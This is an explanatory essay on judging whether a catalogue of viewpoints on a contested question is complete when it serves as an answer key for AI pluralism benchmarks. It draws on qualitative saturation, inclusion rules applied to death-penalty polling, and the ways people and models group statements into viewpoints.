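# How to Tell When a Catalogue of Viewpoints on a Contested Question Is Complete

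## What a catalogue of viewpoints is for and what "complete" can mean

Whether a city should close more of its streets to cars is a contested question. No measurement settles it, and people who agree on the facts still give different answers for different reasons. A catalogue of viewpoints lists those answers, with each entry giving one distinct position and the reasons people hold it. Researchers have begun to use such catalogues as answer keys for testing AI language models. They ask a model the question and count how many of the listed viewpoints its answer represents.

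In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on how models should handle human disagreement, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) illustrate the idea with three positions on car-free streets: expand them broadly, expand them with exemptions, or keep current access. The table below adds reasons and two more positions of a kind found in real disputes over street closures. Both the catalogue and the answer scored against it are invented.

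| Viewpoint in the catalogue | Represented in the model's answer? |
|---|---|
| A. Expand broadly, because quieter streets are safer for walking and cycling | Yes |
| B. Expand with exemptions, because some people cannot manage without a vehicle | Yes |
| C. Keep current access, because people need their cars for work and family | Yes |
| D. Expand only after protecting the surrounding main roads, because displaced traffic harms the people who live on them | No |
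| E. Improve buses and crossings first, because closures without alternatives leave people stranded | No |

The answer also contains a position that the catalogue lacks, namely that the city should charge drivers for entry and leave the streets open.

Coverage is the share of catalogued viewpoints that an answer represents:

Coverage = catalogued viewpoints in the answer ÷ all viewpoints in the catalogue = 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60

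Validity is the share of viewpoints in the answer that appear in the catalogue:

Validity = catalogued viewpoints in the answer ÷ all viewpoints in the answer = 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75

An evaluator needs both coverage and validity because a model can raise its coverage just by listing more positions. An answer that lists twenty positions, including all five in the catalogue, would have a coverage of 1.0 and a validity of 0.25. Paraphrases of the same position have to count once, as Wu and Bodhwani note, or a model could pad its answer by repeating itself.

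The charging proposal is the awkward case because the arithmetic is the same whether the model made it up or many residents hold it and whoever built the catalogue never met them.

Measuring coverage also requires a way to decide whether an answer "represents" a viewpoint, and matching words isn't enough. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked the people who held each viewpoint. They recruited 1,208 participants in the United States, grouped them by how they voted on one another's statements, and treated each group as one viewpoint. Participants rated how well a model's answer represented their own perspective from 1 to 5, and the answer covered a viewpoint if that group's average rating was at least 4. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) break responses from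 natural crowd discussions into small, non-overlapping claims and check how many of them a model's answer covers. Both methods produce a coverage score, but the scores aren't on a common scale because a catalogue entry is a group of people in the first and a single claim in the second.

Coverage as defined above gives every viewpoint equal weight, however few people hold it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compute a version weighted by prevalence, the share of a stated population that holds a viewpoint. On a question about gun control, they found six viewpoints. They imagine an answer that represents two of them: stricter laws, which about 61% of participants favoured, and a mixed position, which about 5% held. The answer's plain coverage is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33, while its weighted coverage is 0.61 + 0.05, or about 0.66.

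### The aim behind the scores

Coverage measures progress towards an aim called Overton pluralism. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, took the name from political science, where the Overton window is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. They call an answer correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. The Overton window W(x) of a question x is the set of all its reasonable answers, except any that a safety rule or similar restriction removes. A model M is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x), meaning that its response contains the whole window.

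Overton pluralism differs from both distributional and steerable pluralism. In distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as a stated population does. If 50% of residents favour A, 30% B and 20% C, half of the model's answers should favour A. In steerable pluralism, a model faithfully follows a perspective that someone requests, such as the priorities of people with limited mobility.

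Read strictly, M(x) = W(x) forbids additions as well as omissions. If the catalogue were identical to the Overton window, a model would meet the standard exactly when coverage and validity both equalled 1. But W(x) has only a definition, not a written list of its members, so any catalogue is an estimate of it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest estimating it by surveying a population, clustering the responses, and then polling again to drop whatever fails a test of reasonableness, such as a minimum level of support. The resulting catalogue can have too many entries as well as too few, and they warn that a badly drawn window can lead a model into false balance, where it presents a fringe claim as one respectable side of a debate.

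It is harder to notice that a catalogue has too few viewpoints than that it has too many. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report that the eight models they tested, all since superseded, had average scores between 0.35 and 0.41 over sixty questions, and they conclude that such models capture only a fraction of the Overton window. That conclusion depends on the denominator, the number of viewpoints counted for each question. Adding more raters doesn't correct an undercount, because people who rate answers against a fixed list cannot choose a viewpoint missing from it. Wu and Bodhwani make this point about even a demographically diverse pool of raters, and they recommend that builders look for perspectives absent from common model outputs.

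### Saturation

Social scientists who interview people usually use saturation to judge whether they have heard everything. Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced the term in *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967), the founding book of a method for building theory from field data. For them, a researcher could stop sampling for a category once further data no longer helped to develop its properties, and only after deliberately looking for groups that might differ. *Saturation in qualitative research* (Saunders, Sim and colleagues, 2017) traces how the term's meaning loosened as it spread to researchers who were not building theories. In some later work, saturation means that further material yields no new codes, which are the labels researchers give to ideas in an interview or text. In other work, it means only that the interviewer keeps hearing the same comments. Saturation has nonetheless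 become the standard defence of a sample's size. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* (Vasileiou, Barnett and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 214 studies from three health journals. Few gave much justification for the number of people interviewed, and those that did appealed most often to saturation or to practical limits.

The version about codes is the closest to a ready-made test for a catalogue, since a catalogue is also a list of labels for what people think. An interviewer stops when no new codes appear, and a catalogue builder could stop when no new viewpoints appear. The original version was more demanding because Glaser and Strauss wanted to understand a category, which can take many more interviews than learning that it exists.

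### Three claims in one word

A builder who calls a catalogue complete may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

The most modest claim of completeness is that nothing new came up in our material. Moser and Korstjens (2017), in *Series*, a guide for newcomers to qualitative research in primary care, describe how teams usually reach this conclusion. New interviews become redundant, the researchers feel a sense of closure, and they decide together to stop, often after two or three more interviews to make sure. Suppose a team interviews twenty residents about car-free streets and hears the last new position in the ninth interview. An advantage of this claim is that anyone with the transcripts can check it. But interviews with twenty neighbours on the same pedestrianised street would also soon stop producing new positions. Guest, Namey and Chen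 (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, caution about judging saturation in retrospect. If a team measures progress as the share of all themes found in its finished set of interviews, the figure reaches 100% by the last interview, whatever the interviews left out.

A stronger claim is that little remains unheard in the population. In its strictest form, which Guest and colleagues cite from the work of van Rijnsoever, every code present in the population has turned up at least once in the sample. Researchers have to infer this from the fact that nothing new came up, and Saunders and colleagues think that inference is shaky. It is a prediction about further interviews based on those already held, and the only direct way to test it is to hold more.

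How far to trust the prediction depends on who was in the sample. About 5% of participants held the mixed position on gun control, for example. At that rate, a random sample of twenty people has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of including nobody who holds it. With sixty people, the chance falls to about 5%. This calculation requires random sampling, so it can't be done for people recruited through friends or from one neighbourhood.

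"Little" is ambiguous here as well. Suppose 97% of a city's residents hold one of the five viewpoints in the table, and the other 3% divide evenly among six viewpoints missing from it. The catalogue then lacks six of the eleven viewpoints, even though the next resident drawn at random has only a 3% chance of adding a new one. Adding all six would barely change prevalence-weighted coverage, but it could greatly change plain coverage, which counts all entries equally.

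The remaining claim is that the list is good enough for its intended use. Guest and colleagues define saturation in a similar way, as the point at which new interviews produce little or no useful information "relative to the study objectives". They let researchers choose a threshold of either no new information or at most 5%, and acknowledge that the choice is subjective. Under another definition in their review, researchers stop when the cost of one more participant exceeds the expected gain in information. Under either definition, whether the list is complete depends on what it is for. A council officer preparing for a public meeting can probably do without a position that one resident in two hundred holds, but a researcher who wants to report that a model ignores rare opinions needs to include it.

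A catalogue that is complete in the population may still not be useful. One with two entries, "close more streets" and "do not close more streets", covers every resident who has made up their mind. But an answer graded against it could get full marks without mentioning any reasons.

### Complete relative to what

All three claims depend on four choices: a population, a date, an inclusion rule and a grain.

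The population comes first because different people hold different views. A list that includes every view held by people living on the affected streets may miss those of delivery drivers, or of commuters who live outside the city and never received the survey. Wu and Bodhwani accept that a benchmark drawn from a single national platform can be useful if its builders name the population it represents. The participants in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study were English speakers in the United States, so their six viewpoints on gun control describe that group and would be an odd standard for judging an answer written for readers in Brazil.

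A catalogue's date matters because people change their minds and find new reasons. Someone who has lived beside a closed street for two years knows things about it that nobody could have known before it closed. Politics also adds positions. In 2023 a British transport secretary objected that traffic schemes would let councils ration road use and police it with cameras, a complaint that a list made several years earlier might well have lacked. Poole-Dayan and colleagues describe their scores as "situated measures, not universal truths" and expect benchmarks to need updating as public debate changes.

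Whether the complaint about rationing belongs in a catalogue depends on the inclusion rule, the stated test that a viewpoint must pass to enter. Small changes in the rule can have large effects. If the gun-control catalogue admitted only viewpoints with at least 10% support, the mixed position would drop out. The four viewpoints that the imagined answer missed together have about 34% of participants, so at most three of them could pass. The change in the rule alone would shrink the catalogue from six entries to four or fewer.

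Grain is how finely the builder splits positions into separate viewpoints. Suppose the builder of the car-free catalogue divides viewpoint B into exemptions for disabled drivers, for deliveries and for residents, so that the catalogue now has seven entries. If the model's answer mentioned only the first of these exemptions, its coverage falls from 3 ÷ 5 to 3 ÷ 7, or from 0.60 to 0.43, though the answer is the same. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) found a similar gap when comparing book reviews by people and by models. Reviews from Gemini-2.5, prompted to write as a range of personas, covered 98% of the topics that the human reviewers discussed, but every model's coverage was considerably lower when counted by perspective.

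How finely a researcher divides positions also affects when they stop. Someone who lumps positions together will hear repetition, and so reach saturation, sooner than someone who splits them, even with the same interviews. Saunders and colleagues therefore reject the idea that reaching saturation shows the coding is trustworthy, because saturation follows automatically from the coding decisions.

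A claim about the population that someone else could check would therefore need roughly this much detail: in spring 2026, no more than 3% of the city's adult residents held a viewpoint missing from the list. Here a viewpoint means a policy plus its main reason, and it counts only if at least 1% of residents support it.

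## Deciding which viewpoints belong on the list

Which viewpoints belong in a catalogue depends on the wording of the question, the population, the date and the inclusion rule. American opinion on the death penalty shows how much each choice matters, because pollsters have asked about it for decades and have sometimes asked people for their reasons.

In May 2003 Gallup asked 1,014 adults whether they favoured the death penalty for people convicted of murder, and then asked them to explain why in their own words. Gallup's *Understanding Americans' Support for the Death Penalty* (2003) lists fifteen kinds of reason from the 715 supporters and eight from the 277 opponents. One of the fifteen, "support/believe in death penalty", isn't a reason, which leaves 22 candidate viewpoints.

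### The question, the people and the date

A survey question that offers only two positions will mostly record those two. The Rose Institute's *How Many Americans Support the Death Penalty?* (2021) reports surveys that offered more options. In October 2020, 32% of respondents supported the death penalty for most or all types of murder, and 40% supported it only for the most aggravated murders. The most common position was therefore one that a yes-or-no question cannot record. Even when Gallup asked an open-ended follow-up question, only 4% of supporters, or about 3% of all adults, said that it depended on the type of crime. Most people don't mention a qualification like this unless asked. The surveys are seventeen years apart and come from different pollsters, but that is unlikely to explain a gap between 3% and 40%.

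Deterrence shows a similar gap. In 2003, 11% of death penalty supporters volunteered it as a reason. When Gallup asked all adults directly in 2006, 34% said that the death penalty deters. The two figures don't conflict, because someone can believe that executions deter murder but support the death penalty for other reasons. But a catalogue builder who counts the holders of a viewpoint has to say whether that means people who volunteer it or people who agree with it when they see it.

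The choice of population can remove a viewpoint. American courts can exclude people from capital juries if their opposition to the death penalty would stop them from applying the law. A catalogue of capital jurors' views would then lack the absolute form of "it is wrong to take a life", the most common objection among the public. The choice also matters when populations differ only in how common a view is. Across four polls in 2002 and 2003, Gallup found that 75% of white adults and 46% of black adults favoured the death penalty.

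The date matters because both support for the death penalty and the reasons for opposing it have changed. Support peaked at 80% in 1994, according to Miller (2026), in *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution*. In November 2026 it was 49%, which Jones (2026), in *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level*, describes as the first reading below 50% since 1971. The share of opponents who mentioned wrongful convictions rose from 11% in 1991 to 25% in 2003. Swift, in *Americans*, reports that by 2014 some opponents objected to the cost of keeping prisoners on death row, which is not among the eight reasons from 2003.

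A viewpoint can even cross a threshold because its side has grown, without becoming more common within that side. In 2003, 13% of death penalty opponents, or 3.6% of all adults, said that punishment should be left to God. By November 2026, 45% of adults opposed the death penalty. If the same share of opponents still gave that reason, they would be 5.9% of adults, and a rule that required 5% would now include the viewpoint.

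### Four kinds of inclusion rule

Builders can choose among at least four kinds of rule, and each hands the decision to different people.

| Rule | Where it comes from | What it admits | What it shuts out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough holders (a prevalence floor) | The minimum threshold of support that Sorensen and colleagues suggest | Any position with enough support, well founded or not | Rare positions and new ones | The people surveyed, and whoever sets the floor |
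| Enough evidence | The evidence half of Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer | Positions with some evidence behind them, however unpopular | Pure value judgements, and claims that the evidence contradicts | Whoever assesses the evidence |
| Acceptance by judges | Wu and Bodhwani's account of viewpoints that people support or regard as defensible | Positions that the judges find defensible, including ones they reject | Positions that the judges find indefensible or don't understand | The panel, and whoever picks it |
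| An editorial rule | Wikipedia's policy on due weight | Significant views in reliable published sources | Views of tiny minorities, and views that no reliable source has published | Editors, who judge the sources |

A prevalence floor seems to require the least judgement of these, since the builder only counts. But a 5% floor excludes a view with 4.9% support and counts one with 5.1% in full. With the prevalence-weighted score that Poole-Dayan and colleagues compute, a rare view can stay on the list and carry less weight.

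An evidence test still depends on opinion, because the assessor has to choose which authorities to trust, and people disagree about that choice. Fane and Surdeanu, in *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, collected 1,139 disputed factual claims from Wikidata, an open database. They argue that a factual question can have several legitimate answers, depending on which sources and authorities a person recognises.

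Judges are asked which viewpoints they find defensible, whereas a poll asks people what they believe. A firm opponent of the death penalty can still agree that the argument from deterrence deserves a hearing. If the judges also deliberate, the builder needs to say whether they decide before or after they talk. *Discursive Representation* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2008) describes a citizens' jury on an environmental issue in which some members began with a position meant to calm the worries of both sides, then moved towards plain support for preservation during the discussion. A list drawn up afterwards might have left out their original compromise.

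Under Wikipedia's policy, editors weigh a view by its prominence in reliable sources, not its popularity with the public. They leave out a position that is common among voters but absent from reputable publications, but may give a paragraph to a scholar's argument that has few followers. Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger wrote in his last draft of the policy, in January 2002, that the site should "fairly represent all sides of a dispute". The current version requires significant views from reliable sources, in proportion, so editors now have to judge a view's significance and the reliability of its sources before including it.

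### Evidence or popularity

Sorensen and colleagues combine two of these rules by counting an answer as reasonable if it has either suggestive evidence or agreement from "significant swaths" of the population.

Popularity alone is enough to put "an eye for an eye" on the list. In 2003, 37% of death penalty supporters, or about 26% of all adults, gave it or something close to it as their reason. It is a claim about what murderers deserve, so crime statistics cannot confirm or refute it.

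"Life sentences don't always mean life in prison" qualifies for the list on evidence alone. Only 1% of death penalty supporters gave it as their reason, about seven people in a survey of roughly a thousand, which is too few to count as a significant swath of the public. But many American life sentences allow parole, so the argument has some basis in fact. The evidence is inconclusive because many states can also impose life without parole, which removes the problem without an execution.

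The objection that innocent people may be convicted passes both tests. A quarter of opponents, or about 7% of adults, raised it, and there is evidence for it. Mic's *Support for the Death Penalty Is at Its Lowest In Decades* cites a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* which estimated that at least 4.1% of people sentenced to death were falsely convicted. This evidence bears only on the objection's factual premise, since a supporter of the death penalty can accept the figure and ask for better appeals. When a catalogue's builder says that a viewpoint on a policy "has evidence", this nearly always means that there is evidence for one of its factual premises.

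Replacing "or" with "and" would remove "an eye for an eye" and "it is wrong to take a life", the most common reason on each side. Any catalogue of the dispute needs both, so "or" is the better choice, but it also lets in a popular error. Some 11% of supporters said executions save taxpayers money, although American studies have generally found that capital cases cost more than cases ending in life imprisonment. To limit false balance, Sorensen and colleagues suggest that an answer could state how much support or certainty each position has. The definition also gives no number for "significant swaths", so two builders could follow it faithfully and produce different lists.

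### Viewpoints with few holders

The political theorists Dryzek and Niemeyer would not set a floor. They propose a Chamber of Discourses, whose members would speak for discourses instead of constituencies. A discourse, in their sense, is a shared way of understanding an issue, including assumptions about who can act, what motivates them and how they relate to one another. It is broader than an opinion about one policy, and most people draw on several.

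Their main argument is that decisions improve when critics can challenge a proposal from every viewpoint. This requires someone to represent each viewpoint, however many people hold it. Allocating seats in proportion to numbers could do harm, because a group that leans one way at the start tends to lean further that way after discussion. They think even a position that nobody holds may be worth representing, and give the example of the devil's advocate, whom the Catholic Church appointed to argue against candidates for sainthood.

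They also doubt that counting people captures what people think. They imagine a government employee who prefers one party on moral grounds but votes for the other because the first might cut her job. A count of votes reflects only her fear for the job. A discourse might even match part of what many people think without matching anyone's whole view, so a survey of people's main reasons could miss it altogether.

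For a catalogue, this would mean that a viewpoint with few holders has the same claim to a place as a popular one. It could also mean adding viewpoints that a poll did not find. Dryzek and Niemeyer list four discourses on criminal justice, favouring retribution, deterrence, social policy and restorative justice. Gallup's 22 reasons include plenty of retribution and some deterrence, but not the argument that the state should deal with the social causes of murder, or that offenders should repair the harm they have done. The nearest reason is "possibility of rehabilitation", which 5% of opponents gave.

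The builder still has to draw a boundary, because Dryzek and Niemeyer want all *relevant* discourses and somebody has to decide which are relevant. They would leave much of that decision to social scientists. In their preferred method, people rank 35 to 60 statements about an issue and researchers look for patterns in the rankings. They admit that this risks "empowering an unaccountable social scientific elite". Their remedies include taking the statements from ordinary political language, using several methods, asking citizens whether the resulting summaries describe them, and making the analysts answer questions at public hearings.

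The analogy between a forum and a catalogue is also weakened because members of a forum know what a devil's advocate is for and can reply to one. When a catalogue is used as an answer key, a position that nobody holds looks the same as one that millions hold, and a model loses marks for leaving it out. A builder who follows Dryzek and Niemeyer should at least record how many people hold each position, even if nobody does.

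### One question under three rules

The table below applies a 1% floor, a 5% floor and an evidence test to the reasons from 2003. It shows ten of the 22 reasons, and the last row gives totals for all 22. The percentages are shares of all 1,014 adults, calculated from the rounded figures Gallup published for each side. Here, a reason passes the evidence test if it has a factual premise with some evidence in its favour.

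| Reason | Share of adults | 1% floor | 5% floor | Evidence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For: an eye for an eye | 26.1% | In | In | Out |
| Against: wrong to take a life | 12.6% | In | In | Out |
| For: saves taxpayers money | 7.8% | In | In | Out |
| For: deters others | 7.8% | In | In | In |
| Against: innocent people may be convicted | 6.8% | In | In | In |
| For: stops the murderer from killing again | 4.9% | In | Out | In |
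| Against: punishment belongs to God | 3.6% | In | Out | Out |
| Against: courts apply it unfairly | 1.1% | In | Out | In |
| For: life sentences don't always mean life | 0.7% | Out | Out | In |
| For: relieves prison overcrowding | 0.7% | Out | Out | Out |
| **Entries on the list, out of 22** | | **20** | **6** | **9** |

Eleven of the 22 reasons rest on a factual claim. The assessor rejects two of them, the one about money and the one about overcrowding. Fewer than 4,000 people were on death row in 2003, out of more than a million in American prisons, so executing all of them would have freed very little space. "Deters others" and "does not deter" are both listed because research has not settled whether executions deter crime.

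The 5% list and the evidence list share only two entries, deterrence and wrongful conviction. Including viewpoints that meet either rule gives a list of 13, while requiring both gives a list of 2. Suppose a model's answer mentions retribution, deterrence, the wrongness of killing and wrongful conviction. It covers 4 of the 6 viewpoints on the 5% list (0.67), 4 of the 20 on the 1% list (0.20) and 2 of the 9 on the evidence list (0.22).

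Some of these decisions are closer than they look in the table. Because Gallup rounded its figures, the share of adults who wanted to stop murderers from killing again could be anywhere from 4.6% to 5.3%, on either side of the 5% cutoff. About eleven people said that courts apply the death penalty unfairly, and ten would have put that reason below the 1% floor. If a reason needs support from 5% of the people on its own side, instead of 5% of all adults, the list grows from 6 entries to 11. Merging "an eye for an eye" with "they deserve it" would also change the count.

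### The evaluator's politics

One could object that a boundary builds the politics of whoever draws it into the list. The 5% floor leaves four reasons for the death penalty and two against. The evidence test leaves five for and four against, and removes every religious reason on both sides. Models trained to score well on these two lists would learn to describe different disputes.

The objection is correct but limited, and leading researchers concede much of it. Sorensen and colleagues accept that pluralism may never be completely neutral, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite work arguing that true political neutrality is impossible. An evaluator cannot avoid the problem by rewarding whatever sounds least partisan. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared seven models on fifteen questions, those with higher coverage tended to be the ones that people in another study had judged more politically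 slanted (a correlation of −0.41). Seven models are too few to establish a pattern, but the researchers plausibly suggest that a bland centrist answer can seem neutral because it leaves out minority views.

Other people can contest and vary a published rule, which they can't do with an unstated rule or a builder's private sense of what is reasonable. Anyone who thinks a 5% floor is too high can recalculate the scores at 1% and see whether the ranking of models changes. If it does, readers know that the ranking depends on a political choice. Otherwise, the dispute over the floor matters less for that purpose.

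The reply works only if the builder keeps a record of the viewpoints the rule excluded. Someone who receives a list of six viewpoints cannot recover the other sixteen. The builder therefore needs to publish every candidate, with its number of holders and the reason for admitting or rejecting it, though even a full record will omit viewpoints that never came up. Wu and Bodhwani similarly say that datasets should record who proposed and who validated each viewpoint, including any disagreement over what counts as relevant or defensible.

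### A separate list for each group

A builder can also let the reference set for a question differ from group to group, as Wu and Bodhwani proposed in October 2026. Researchers would put the same question to several well-sampled groups, gather candidate viewpoints and record which ones each group considers relevant or defensible. They could then calculate coverage and validity separately for each group and measure how much the groups' lists overlap. In Wu and Bodhwani's survey, the four works on Overton pluralism that met their criteria all used a single undivided population.

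Across the four polls of 2002 and 2003, 48% of black adults opposed the death penalty. If 13% of those opponents said that punishment belongs to God, as opponents in general did, then 6.2% of black adults held that view. It would meet a 5% floor on a separate list for black adults but not on the national list, where its share was 3.6%.

Wu and Bodhwani's proposal would rightly rule out that calculation as grounds for an entry. They insist that a viewpoint should never get credit just because people associate it with a group; respondents from the group have to support it. The calculation assumes that black opponents give the same reasons as other opponents, which a separate list ought to test.

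Testing it takes many more interviews. The four polls together included 240 black adults, so the one with a question about reasons probably reached about 60, of whom about 29 opposed the death penalty. In a group of 60, three people are enough to meet a 5% floor.

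## Deciding when two statements express the same viewpoint

Someone has to decide which remarks express the same viewpoint before a builder can count who holds it. The ten remarks below are invented answers to the question about car-free streets, listed in the order an interviewer heard them. The letters A to E stand for the five viewpoints in the earlier catalogue on that question.

| | Statement | Two viewpoints | Five | Nine |
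|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Close more of them. I'm slow, and I want to cross without being hit." | Close more now | A | Safer on foot |
| 2 | "Leave them open. My shift starts at five and I have to drive." | Don't close more now | C | Driving to work |
| 3 | "Close them, but my carer has to park outside." | Close more now | B | Exempt carers |
| 4 | "Fix the buses first. The last one leaves at seven." | Don't close more now | E | Evening buses |
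| 5 | "Close more, so my children can cycle to school." | Close more now | A | Safer by bike |
| 6 | "Not until you protect the main road. Lorries already keep us awake." | Don't close more now | D | Main-road noise |
| 7 | "Better buses first. I can't get home at night without a car." | Don't close more now | E | Evening buses |
| 8 | "Leave them open. I drive my mother to hospital every week." | Don't close more now | C | Driving relatives |
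| 9 | "Close them, but let vans deliver to my shop." | Close more now | B | Exempt deliveries |
| 10 | "Not until you protect the main road. My daughter has asthma and we live on it." | Don't close more now | D | Main-road pollution |

All three sortings are defensible. Suppose the interviewer stops once three statements in a row add no new viewpoint. If the statements are sorted into two viewpoints, the interviewer stops after the fifth statement, and if they are sorted into five, after the ninth. If they are sorted into nine, the interviewer has not stopped by the last statement, because each of the last three added a viewpoint.

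A coarse list looks complete sooner because each entry combines several finer ones, so more people hold it and it tends to turn up earlier. Say 10% of residents hold viewpoint D, half of them because of noise and half because of pollution. A random sample of 20 residents has a 12% chance (0.90²⁰) of including nobody who holds D, but about a 60% chance of including nobody from at least one of the two groups.

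### Four ways to group statements

When people group statements, two statements express the same viewpoint if a coder judges that both fit one entry in a codebook. A good codebook gives each entry a definition, an example, and rules for what it includes and excludes. Those rules determine how finely the codebook divides viewpoints. For example, if the entry for exemptions excludes deliveries, deliveries need their own entry. The usual error is inconsistency, because two coders can read the same rule differently. Jain, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics*, note that even trained coders often reach only moderate agreement.

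A language model can also judge whether two statements express the same viewpoint. *Reflections on Inductive Thematic Saturation as a potential metric* (De Paoli and Mathis, 2024) describes a procedure in which a model lists the codes in each interview, and a second prompt asks whether each code "conveys the same idea or meaning" as anything already on the list. If the model answers "true", the code counts as a duplicate. The prompts affect how finely the model separates viewpoints, sometimes in ways a builder wouldn't expect. In *Further Explorations on the Use of Large Language Models for Thematic Analysis*, De Paoli (2024) asked for code descriptions of 15 words instead of 40. The model then produced about 15 codes per interview instead of 12, and merged a smaller share of them as duplicates.

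The choice of model also matters. Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026), in *Who Writes the Codebook?*, gave eight models the same fifteen interviews on each of six workplace topics, with the same instructions and the same cap on the number of codes. GPT-4.1 averaged 15 codes per topic and DeepSeek v4-pro averaged 25. On workload, GPT-4.1 wrote three codes and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote five, including separate codes for working hours, recovery time and stress. Opus averaged fewer codes per topic than DeepSeek, about 22, but its codebooks covered more of the interviews. Using its own codebooks, Opus assigned a code to 74% of all passages, compared with 66% for DeepSeek using its own. Each model wrote only one codebook per topic, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

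A model typically errs by classifying statements consistently, but in its own way. When the eight models applied a shared codebook several times, agreement between runs of the same model ranged from 0.78 to 0.91, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement between different models was only about 0.69. Three runs of one model are therefore a poor substitute for three coders. Wu and Bodhwani advise checking automated judges against people, especially on perspectives that may be unfamiliar to the judge.

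Clustering text embeddings replaces the judgement with a similarity score. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Two statements count as the same viewpoint if their similarity exceeds a threshold, or if a clustering algorithm puts them in one group. *More Is Not More* (2026), which measures the diversity of opinions in model outputs, uses a threshold of 0.65, and Jain and colleagues merge themes above 0.70. Raising the threshold splits the list more finely, but neither number corresponds to a particular idea of a viewpoint, so a builder has to read which statements merge at each setting. Embeddings also tend to group texts by topic. "Close them, but let the vans in" and "close them, and keep the vans out" share most of their words but express opposite positions on the vans.

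Some clustering methods, such as k-means, require the researcher to choose the number of clusters in advance, so that number can't count as a discovery about how many perspectives people have. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* clusters sentences from book reviews into topics, then clusters the reviews by the topics they contain. K-means is one of the methods it uses for the second step.

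Clustering people by their votes, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues did, ignores wording. Under this method, two people hold the same viewpoint if they agree and disagree with the same statements, and the number of clusters determines how finely viewpoints are divided. The typical error is to merge people who want the same thing for different reasons. The shift worker and the mother of the child with asthma might both vote against closing more streets this year. Unless somebody has submitted a statement that divides them, such as "protect the main road and then close the rest", their votes will look alike. The method can also merge a small group into the nearest large one.

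An evaluator can avoid grouping statements. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares model outputs with individual human responses, which requires no predefined categories. But this method produces no list of viewpoints, so it cannot give the kind of coverage score discussed here.

### People and models on the same 99 transcripts

A coarse list fills up early, so a claim that models reach saturation faster than people is hard to interpret. *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (Parkington, Teferra and colleagues, 2025) compared an experienced human coder with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on 99 transcripts of interviews with healthcare workers who had gone through a stressful virtual-reality simulation. With prompts alone, the model found no new codes after 15 to 20 transcripts. When it could also consult a standard guide to thematic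 analysis, it found none after 10 to 15. The human coder needed 20 to 30 transcripts for frequent codes and all 99 for more scattered ones, such as those about how realistic the simulation was.

Much of the gap looks like a difference in level of detail. The human coder finished with 65 codes under 7 headings, or about nine per heading, while the models finished with 22 codes under 10 headings, or about two per heading.

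But coarser coding can't explain all of the difference between the models and the human coder. If the models had only been coarser, their lists would have covered everything the human coder found, but a third of the nine broad themes that the human researchers identified had no counterpart in either model's output. In a subset of twenty transcripts, neither model picked out 44% of the passages that the human researchers had marked. On realism, the topic for which the human coder needed every transcript, the lists were closer in length, with eight codes from the models and eleven from the human. There the models may have been quicker, or they may have missed the rarest codes.

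The models may have stopped finding new codes early because they were quicker than the person or because their codes were broader. One way to tell would be to group the 65 human codes under the models' 22 where they fit, then check when the last of the 22 first appeared in the human coding. If it appeared by about the twentieth transcript, the models were no quicker than the person at finding codes that broad. Any human codes that fit nowhere are ones the models missed. Until somebody does this, the fact that a model stopped finding new codes early is weak evidence that the remaining interviews contain nothing new.

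Models are not always coarser than human coders, either. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025) had four experts compare human and model codes for interviews with software engineers, without knowing which were which. The experts preferred the models' codes 61% of the time, but complained that the models split the material unnecessarily. Early versions of the prompt had produced codes that were too broad, and the researchers went through eight versions before the comparison. The coarseness that Parkington and colleagues found may therefore be due as much to their instructions as to the model.

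### Saturation in codebooks written by models

De Paoli and Mathis tried to measure saturation directly in a model's codebook. GPT-3.5 produced 534 codes from 39 interviews with software engineers, then merged the duplicates to leave 66. For ten interviews with data science teachers, merging reduced 135 codes to 53. In both sets, the number of distinct codes kept rising in roughly a straight line as interviews were added. It would have levelled off if later interviews had contributed few new ideas.

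De Paoli and Mathis suggest that the possible codes may far outnumber those that a few dozen interviews can bring up. They propose measuring saturation by the ratio of distinct codes to all codes, with a lower ratio meaning more saturation:

Engineers: 66 ÷ 534 = 0.12

Teachers: 53 ÷ 135 = 0.39

This ratio measures repetition, and interviews can be very repetitive while still adding something new each time. Each interview with an engineer produced about 14 codes, of which 1.7 on average were new. If that continued for another hundred interviews, the ratio would stay near 0.12 while the list grew by about 170 codes.

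Adding material can also lower the ratio while lengthening the list. De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, used GPT-4o and a different merging procedure on interviews about parenting with traits of borderline personality disorder. Parents' interviews gave 146 codes, which merged into 52 (a ratio of 0.36), and practitioners' gave 115, which merged into 49 (0.43). Coding both groups together gave 273 codes, which merged into 84 (0.31). By this measure the combined set is the most saturated of the three, though it has the longest list.

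Flanders, Nungsari and Cheong (2025), in *Big Meaning*, object that De Paoli and Mathis never reached a point where new codes stopped appearing, and did not use resampling to see how much the curve depended on differences between interviews. De Paoli and Mathis acknowledge that the order of the interviews may also matter.

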